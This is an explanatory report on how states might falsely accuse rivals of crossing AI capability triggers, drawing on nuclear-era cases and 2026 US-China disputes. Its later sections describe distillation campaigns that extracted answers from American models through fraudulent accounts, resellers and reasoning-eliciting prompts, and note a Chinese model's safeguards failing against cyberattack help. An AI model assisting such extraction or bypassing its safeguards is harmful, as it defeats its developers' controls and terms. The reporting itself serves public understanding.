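# False and exaggerated accusations that a rival state's AI crossed a capability trigger

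## What would it mean to accuse a rival of crossing an AI capability trigger?

States have accused one another of breaking agreements on nuclear tests and chemical weapons. Some of those accusations proved true, and others rested on invented, exaggerated, selective or misread evidence. Researchers have proposed similar agreements for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. One possible version would let work continue until a system reaches a named level of danger and would then require a stop. Under such an agreement, a government could claim that a rival's system had reached that level when it had not, and the claim might be enough to lead to sanctions or a halt. No such agreement exists yet, so nobody has made this accusation in its full legal form.

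### Triggers, halts and compute thresholds

A capability trigger is a defined level of AI ability that sets off an agreed consequence when a system reaches it. One example is the ability to automate AI research, meaning to do the work of the scientists and engineers who now build AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that this ability could start a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research behind better AI systems, and might get well past human level within months or a few years.

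A conditional halt stops training or deployment only after a system crosses a trigger. A government that accuses a rival of crossing the trigger is therefore claiming that a rule has just begun to apply, which is unusual in arms control. The rival may have done nothing forbidden up to that day, whereas a state that secretly tests a nuclear weapon breaks a rule already in force. The accuser can then make the more serious charge that the rival knew its system had crossed the trigger and kept training. The drafters of a conditional halt would have to decide whether crossing the trigger is an offence or only hiding it is, and whether the halt binds only the state with the system or every party.

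A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. It stands in for capability because it is easier to measure. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The total is the number of chips times their speed times the hours they run. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second will reach 10^24 in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. An inspector with reliable records of the chips and the hours can check the total without running the model.

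Suppose one agreement has a trigger at automated AI research and another has a compute threshold at 10^24 operations. A laboratory with poor data and dated methods uses 5 × 10^24 operations on a model and gets a middling chatbot, so it has crossed the threshold without coming near the trigger. A better laboratory crosses the trigger with only 8 × 10^23 operations, which is under the threshold, because its model can run research projects alone.

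The gap between the two measures widens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that trend held, an ability that takes 10^24 operations now would take about 3.3 × 10^23 next year and 10^22 in a little over four years. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, or close to two years of ordinary progress.

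Triggers have a different weakness, which is that a model's abilities can't be measured directly. Test results depend on elicitation (the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to get the most from a model), so two competent teams could test the same model in the same week and report opposite results. A model could even cross a trigger months after its training ends because somebody gave it better tools, and nothing new would appear in the training records.

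### Four kinds of wrong accusation

A government might announce that a rival's laboratory has a system that automates AI research when the laboratory has no such system. The announcement could be wrong in several ways.

Somebody may have fabricated the evidence for an accusation, such as a forged test log. Or the accuser may have exaggerated real evidence. For example, an intelligence service might learn that a model completes some research tasks when engineers set them up and check the results, and a minister might then tell the press that the model does research by itself. An accuser can also mislead by selecting true statements, for instance by publishing three tests in which the model succeeded and withholding thirty in which it failed. Finally, the accuser may be honestly mistaken. Analysts might take a high test score for real ability when the answers had leaked into the model's training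 data, or mistake a building full of chips that serve ordinary customers for a secret training site.

Two terms from the study of intelligence and arms races each cover more than one of these kinds. Strategic alarmism means overstating a rival's capability, or the danger it poses, to gain an advantage, and a government can do that by fabricating, exaggerating or selecting evidence. Politicized intelligence is intelligence whose content, wording or selection has been distorted to support a policy. An analyst can produce it without lying, for example by dropping a caveat because the minister dislikes caveats. An honest mistake is neither, though it can harm the accused just as much.

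Real cases will be harder to classify, because an accusation passes through many people. For example, an informant might invent a story, an analyst might believe it but note some doubts, and a minister might announce it without mentioning them. The informant lied, the analyst made a mistake and the minister exaggerated, so it would be hard to say what "the accuser" knew.

An accusation can be true even if the evidence for it is bad. If the rival shows that the test log was forged, outsiders lose one reason to believe the accusation, but the rival's laboratory might still have the system.

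### Why the accused and outsiders cannot tell them apart

The accused government knows its own laboratories best, so it can often tell that a claim is wrong, but it usually cannot tell why the accuser made the mistake. The accuser's evidence comes largely from national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and signal interception, and publishing an intercept reveals how the state obtained it. Officials who know that a claim is false but cannot see the evidence behind it will be tempted to call it a lie, even when an analyst misread a satellite photograph.

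An accused government may also not know everything its country's AI can do. In many countries private companies build the strongest models, and the government may know only what a company has reported. The company may have tested with weak elicitation and understated its model's capabilities, so the government could sincerely deny an accusation that is true.

Third countries have only an announcement and a denial to go on. Guilty and innocent governments both deny such charges, so third countries learn nothing from the denial. They learn a little more from a refusal to admit inspectors, but perhaps less than one would think, because an innocent government has good reasons to refuse. Inspectors might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or see military work unrelated to the charge. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider initially gives the accusation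 a 20% chance of being true, and expects a guilty state to refuse inspection 95% of the time and an innocent state 80% of the time. After a refusal, that chance rises to about 23%. Observers who treat a refusal as a confession are assuming that innocent states admit inspectors, and an agreement would have to make that assumption true before anyone could rely on it.

The same uncertainty protects a real violator. A government that has crossed a trigger can plausibly call the accusation a smear, cite past intelligence failures, and say the accuser only wants to hold back a competitor. The accuser can answer only by showing evidence it may not want to reveal. Each exposed false accusation also makes later false denials easier to believe. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of suspicion particularly between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. They argue that if states merely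 volunteered their AI chips for monitoring, each of the two would assume the other was hiding some.

### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force contains a capability trigger. The United States and China have a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither requires anyone to stop anything.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 up to the end of November: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Just before the Washington summit, officials held a first conversation about AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry. At the summit, the two governments committed to holding a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to setting up a channel for communicating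 about incidents.

The United States and China described the deal in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both texts. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. But in the research literature, superintelligence means AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, and in that sense an "SI incident" could not yet happen. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to adopt the new term, which the Chinese text does not use.

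The bigger gap concerns the channel itself. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, and what notice each side would owe the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An official who wanted to use it to accuse the other side would find no rule allowing or forbidding this.

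Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in setting up the channel, explained the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would share methods for testing models, warn each other of serious incidents and try to avoid misunderstandings. Sharing test methods is the part most relevant to triggers, because two governments that cannot agree on how to test a model will not agree on whether it has crossed one. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another ChinaTechNews.com report.

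Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and wanted at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also spoke against strong regulation of the technology that day. The next day Bessent described a firmer agreement, saying in a television interview that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

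The Chinese account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and says that AI must always remain under human control. The article doesn't mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. If American officials accused China of breaking it, Chinese officials could reply that they had never agreed to it in those terms, with no joint public text to settle the matter.

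### A draft that limits compute

The most detailed public text of an agreement to halt AI development is a proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring by the coalition of member states for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the draft would forbid anyone to repeat either run. To make the limits enforceable, it also forbids owners to gather more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100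 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, including inspections of suspected sites, and a separate clause covers protective actions against a suspected violator. Scher and colleagues want a small council so that the rules can change quickly, but in an early dispute between the two countries, its only members would be the accuser and the accused.

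The halt begins when the agreement does, regardless of what any model can do. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for not waiting until a model becomes dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and once such a system exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. They concede that an unconditional halt has drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI that would never have been dangerous. It also narrows what a state can be accused of. The typical charge would be that a rival ran too many operations or hid some chips, and inspectors can count both.

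However, better algorithms would gradually make a fixed compute threshold ineffective, so the draft also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and asks states to check on one another through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Deciding whether a particular project falls under that ban requires judgment about where the work leads, which cannot be determined by counting chips. A government that wanted to exaggerate would have more room to do so here than anywhere else in the draft.

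## Why would a state make a false or exaggerated accusation?

A capability trigger would give each of the two leading AI powers a rule it could use against its main competitor. The best evidence on how states act when tempted to do this comes from nuclear weapons, where governments have for decades made accusations, exaggerated and kept quiet. There is also some evidence in how politicians and companies already talk about AI competition.

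### What an accuser can gain

An accuser would gain most from a halt that bound only its rival, because its own laboratories could keep training. Some people openly say they want to slow competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg was not proposing false accusations, but a one-sided halt would slow a rival. If the halt bound every party, the accuser would have to stop too and would gain much less, although a government that feared falling further behind might accept that.

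An accusation can also win support for sanctions or export controls. Controls on advanced chips work poorly if one producing country keeps selling, but companies lose money when their government joins the controls. A government that has hesitated for that reason will find it easier to join if it thinks the buyer has broken an agreement on dangerous AI.

A state may also accuse a rival to excuse its own breakout, meaning an open move past a limit it had accepted. A current dispute over nuclear testing shows how this could work. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that he made the charge immediately after recalling President Trump's announcement that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with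 other countries. China's foreign ministry called the charge a "fabrication of pretexts". A February 2026 analysis in Asia Times found it plausible that Washington wanted to justify new tests of its own, whether or not China had tested anything. Nobody has shown that the accusation is false, but it would serve equally well as a pretext if it were true.

The same accusation may have given Washington leverage in talks. DiNanno spoke in the week that the last US-Russian nuclear treaty expired, while the administration was trying to bring China into a new one (Washington Examiner, *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*). By September American officials were quietly talking with China about its arsenal, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October the administration was pressing for reciprocal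 visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). The two governments might have held these talks anyway, so the sequence is weak evidence that the accusation worked.

Alarm about a rival is also useful at home. American politicians and lobbyists often cite a race with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly, which is in the companies' direct interest. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters advertised with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president that America "Must Win the AI War". He ran it the day after attending Trump's inauguration.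 Claims about who is ahead in a race are much vaguer than an accusation that a rival has crossed a trigger. But the same people would have a use for the accusation, since a safety law at home is harder to defend if voters think China has already built what the law is meant to prevent.

### What an accuser risks

A government caught making a false accusation loses the benefit it sought, and other governments will discount its next warning, even if that warning is true. American officials had this problem after their case for war in Iraq collapsed. In October 2025, Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association called American claims about very small Russian and Chinese nuclear tests unsubstantiated and warned that such claims damage American credibility, Asia Times reported.

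An accuser that publishes its evidence also puts its sources at risk. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe how the United States won support at home and abroad during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They report that in March 1963 the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment, which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

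How much intelligence access a state risks by disclosing evidence depends on the source. On 6 February, during the 2026 dispute, American officials gave the date of the alleged test, and on 17 February they gave its time and magnitude. On 23 February they cited the record of a seismic station in Kazakhstan, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026). Disclosing a seismic record risks fairly little, because China knows that its neighbours listen for earthquakes. Disclosing a message copied from inside a Chinese AI laboratory would risk far more, since the laboratory would look for the leak and close it.

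The accused state can also retaliate. In June 2026 *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, accused the United States of hyping a "China AI Threat". It supported the charge with reporting from the American magazine Wired about a non-profit that ran a campaign to spread fear of China and was linked to a political fund financed by technology investors. Under an AI agreement, the accused state could go further and demand an inspection of the accuser's laboratories, which would worry a country that wanted to keep the most advanced models secret.

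Another drawback of a breakout on a pretext is that rivals can use the same excuse. After Trump threatened to resume nuclear testing, President Putin ordered the Russian military to prepare options for doing the same. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, reported that Putin's spokesman said Russia would test if the United States did.

### When a false accusation pays

A state can expect to benefit from a false accusation when the chance that others believe it, multiplied by the gain if they do, exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss.

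Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if others believe its accusation and loses 30 if the accusation is exposed as false or exaggerated. If the chance of being believed is 50%, the expected gain is 5. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 6, which is more than the expected gain. If the chance of exposure is only 10%, the expected loss falls to 3 and the state benefits on average from making the accusation. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of exposure is about 17%.

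Testing a disputed claim therefore deters false accusers only if they are likely to be exposed and would lose a lot from exposure. With the same expected gain of 5, an accuser who would lose only 4 from exposure should go ahead even if exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the loss would have to be above 250 to deter the accuser.

False accusations are harder to deter because a leader may enjoy the gain this year and leave the loss to a successor. Suppose an accusation brings a gain of 5 and has a 20% chance of exposure, which would bring a loss of 30. The expected loss is 6, so the accusation is a bad bet. If the leader counts only a third of the future loss, the expected loss falls to 2 and the accusation becomes a good bet. The accuser may also keep part of the gain after exposure, because the rival cannot recover the months it spent not training.

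A government that wanted to make a false accusation safely would choose one that monitoring could not settle. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, said it had picked up two events on the day of the alleged Chinese test, both far too small for it to identify the cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. In AI, a claim that a rival has a secret model that automates research would also be hard to settle.

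The possibility of false accusations matters for verification, which researchers usually design to catch cheats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, plans for states that may spend billions of dollars on secretly breaking an agreement. If inspectors find no sign of cheating, the accused state may still have hidden it well. To expose a false accuser, they must be able to show that the accused is innocent. Someone must also send them, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested the challenge inspection that the treaty allows.

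### Sincere exaggeration and the missile gap

The condition above describes an accuser who knows the charge is false, but many exaggerations come from people who believe them. The best-known example is the "missile gap", the belief in the United States between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). No treaty limited these missiles at the time, so nobody was accusing the Soviet Union of a breach. But an AI accuser could make the same mistake of overestimating what a secretive rival had built.

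In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 history by the intelligence official Howard Stoertz that the CIA (1970) later kept as an official record. In February 1960 the agencies projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. Their October 1963 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), put the deployment of the first-generation Soviet ICBM at four launchers, all at one complex, which means the February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times the number deployed.

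Part of the error came from worst-case analysis. The agencies had good evidence of missile tests but almost none of production or deployment. Stoertz wrote that they refused to treat the lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles were deployed. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them. Politicians and the press then compared what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build. The Defense Department did not start to present what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960, according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

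Rivalry between agencies pushed the numbers further apart. In their dissents, the Air Force often gave higher figures and the Army often gave lower ones. Thielmann notes that the Air Force benefited as an institution from a large Soviet threat, and that Democrats, including John F. Kennedy in the 1960 presidential campaign, benefited politically from quoting its figures. He adds that it is hard to be sure of anyone's motives. Many of the experts were certainly sincere. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND research institute, recalled that his colleagues were convinced they were in a desperate race, according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

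The fear of missing a real threat also made the estimate slow to correct. In April 1960 a group of analysts from several agencies reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, its test range at Tyuratam, and briefed the director of the CIA. But the official forecast was still much the same at the November election. British analysts made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme from very similar raw intelligence, so the American conclusion did not follow from the evidence alone. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, contributed to the overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". An AI company that exaggerates its own models to impress investors could mislead a foreign intelligence service in the same way.

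The argument ended with a satellite mission in late 1961, which, according to Day in *Of myths and missiles*, gave the first definitive proof that Siberia was not full of hidden missiles. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", though American analysts could not count missiles either until they had photographs from space. Photographs cannot show what an AI model can do, so a mistaken belief about a rival's model could last longer.

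The threat of exposure deters sincere accusers less than liars. With the same invented numbers, if inspectors would expose a false charge half the time, a liar has an expected loss of 15 and an expected gain of 5, and so stays quiet. An official who is 80% sure that the charge is true sees only a 10% chance of exposure (20% times 50%) and an expected loss of 3, and so goes ahead. If officials who are 80% sure are right 80% of the time, one in five of their accusations will be false.

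### Do states accuse too seldom?

Carnegie and Carson (2019) describe the opposite problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They argue that states often want to reveal a rival's violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. In 1978, for instance, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against Pakistan, but said nothing.

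Governments may also stay silent to protect the rule. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and could not be pressured into giving it up. American officials feared that an open admission would push Arab states to seek weapons or Soviet protection, and would make other countries less willing to join the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States did pass on what it knew about South Korea's programme in the 1970s, when it expected South Korea to back down. A government that discovered a rival's AI had crossed a trigger, and could not stop it, might similarly keep quiet for fear that everyone else would abandon the halt.

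This is good evidence that making an accusation can hurt the accuser and that real violations go unreported. It is less reassuring about false accusations, because American officials believed the violations in these cases were real. A government that invents a charge has no source to protect and can cite secrecy as its reason for showing no evidence. The need to protect sources therefore deters truthful accusers more than liars. Suppose governments have grounds for eight true accusations and are tempted to make two false ones. If secrecy stops half of the true accusations and none of the false ones, the public hears four true and two false, and the false share rises from a fifth to a third.

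A government that wants an agreement to survive has a reason to avoid a scandal that might destroy it, but a government racing the accused in AI might gain from the accusation even if the agreement collapsed.

Carnegie and Carson propose that states submit sensitive evidence to an international body that can keep it secret. That would make it easier to report a real violation, and harder to use secrecy as an excuse for showing no evidence. But they warn that the accuser would still choose which evidence to hand over, so a selective accusation might pass a confidential review.

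## What have the United States and China already accused each other of over AI?

The accusations between the United States and China over AI have so far been mostly about copying. American companies and officials say Chinese developers built their models partly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. A company can distil its own models to make cheaper versions, or it can send a competitor's model huge numbers of questions and train on the replies. China rejects the charges, says American companies distil Chinese models too, and accuses Washington of looking for excuses to hold back a competitor.

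### The companies' charges

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its R1 model in early 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, as Just Security recounts. DeepSeek has said that it used text collected from the web to train V3, the model it built R1 on, and that it did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That denial covers only V3 and OpenAI, and because of the word "intentionally", it does not rule out training on ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online.

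In February 2026 OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, some of them "through new, obfuscated methods", as Defense One (2026) reported. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

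Anthropic also explained how it had identified each developer. It compared internet addresses and the data attached to each request, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same users. Anthropic traced the request data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

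Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but its post contains no logs, and the one prompt it prints only approximates the real ones. Anthropic also competes with all three developers, and it argued in the same post for restricting China's access to chips. But it named companies and gave numbers, and it would be harmed if a leak or a court case showed that its claims were wrong.

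### The White House and the sanctions threat

The US government took up the accusation in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, Newsday reported. The memo named no company, but a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Dawn reported that one aim of the cable was to "lay the groundwork" for further action.

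Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a panel from several US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. According to Stan, the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that did very well in independent tests. Within days Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. Bessent repeated the threat on 21 July. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported the same day that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models.

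China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said that the American actions "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis, and promised to take all necessary measures if the United States harmed Chinese interests. The ministry also argued that copying cannot explain Chinese models, because they come out very soon after the American models they supposedly copy and some of them already lead the world.

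The timing of Kimi K3 slightly supports this argument. American officials say that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. That is too short to build a large model from scratch. But developers can add distilled answers late in training, and if MiniMax really changed targets within a day, five weeks would be long enough to collect and use a lot of data.

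The ministry also accused many American AI companies of distilling Chinese models. It named none, but there is at least one public example. Asia Times reported that the American company Thinking Machines Lab started the later training of its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines disclosed this, and Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download. The American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use as well as copying, so the two cases are not equivalent, but they do show that distillation alone cannot be the offence.

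### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency, the US cyber defence agency (CISA) and the FBI made the fullest accusation two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024.

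The advisory gives dates and names the American models that each company allegedly used. It alleges that the companies hid their requests by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, going through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying data, and switching routes automatically when an American company blocked one. The Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations.

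That detail is mostly findings, with little of the evidence behind them. For DeepSeek, the advisory lists twelve American models and nine kinds of skill, but it includes no account records, traffic samples or explanation of how the agencies traced the requests. Some of the detail is also wrong or careless. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The Moonshot list has eighteen entries. One is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, and two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are names for the same Google model.

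The accusation may still be true despite these errors. A wrong end date would explain the first one, and nobody would distil eighteen models by accident. But a government accused on this evidence under a treaty would begin its defence by pointing to the errors, and some third countries would take that defence seriously.

The advisory may also add less independent support than the names of three agencies suggest. It describes prompts that ask a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had described the same technique in February. The advisory does not say how much of its information came from intelligence. If the agencies worked largely from the American companies' own data, the advisory and the companies' posts are close to a single source.

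The claim about the Chinese state is the weakest part. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but gave no reason, even when they repeated it in the section on attribution. The Next Web pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies and said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice.

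The agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would punish people on suspicion alone. The Next Web noted that an ordinary customer whom a company wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China responded the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. Neither statement addressed the dates, models or methods in the advisory. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

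### How much did the copying matter?

There is good evidence that some Chinese developers trained on answers from American models. Two American companies and three agencies say they did. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) also reports that, in November, a person familiar with the plans of the Chinese developer Z.AI said better American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The source is anonymous and Z.AI did not immediately comment, but safeguards against distillation could only delay a company that was relying on it.

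How much the copying matters is much less certain, and Americans describe its importance in very different terms. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, Just Security reported. Anthropic wrote that the advances depend on it "in significant part". The agencies called it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

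The number of copied tokens is a poor guide to how much the copying helped. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens of text, so billions of copied tokens are a small share, but developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of good material can improve a model a lot. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese companies could do. Z.AI has shown that it can improve without a new flagship. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times the size.

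The two governments also disagree about whether distillation is theft. The advisory says the Chinese companies broke American companies' terms of use, while Beijing says the American threats have no legal backing. CyberScoop noted that the American companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies illegally trained models on their work.

### Measures taken since

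In October the United States imposed sanctions over stolen AI technology, but not over distillation. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, blocks the property of Chinese entities, including two venture capital funds. The sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) explains that the State Department had designated five entities connected with Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents from Google. Readers who remember Bessent's July threat could easily think these sanctions carried it out.

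On 16 November the Commerce Department then issued a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips they are barred from buying. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

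Members of Congress want the government to go further. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended that the government penalize the extraction. The report has a classified annex, so the public cannot tell how much of its case depends on secret evidence.

### American tests of Chinese models

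The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also runs Chinese and American models through the same tests to compare their capabilities. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released roughly six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released roughly four months earlier. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

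CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software weakness. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The British involvement makes the result harder to dismiss as American propaganda, although such scores depend heavily on how the testers set up the test.

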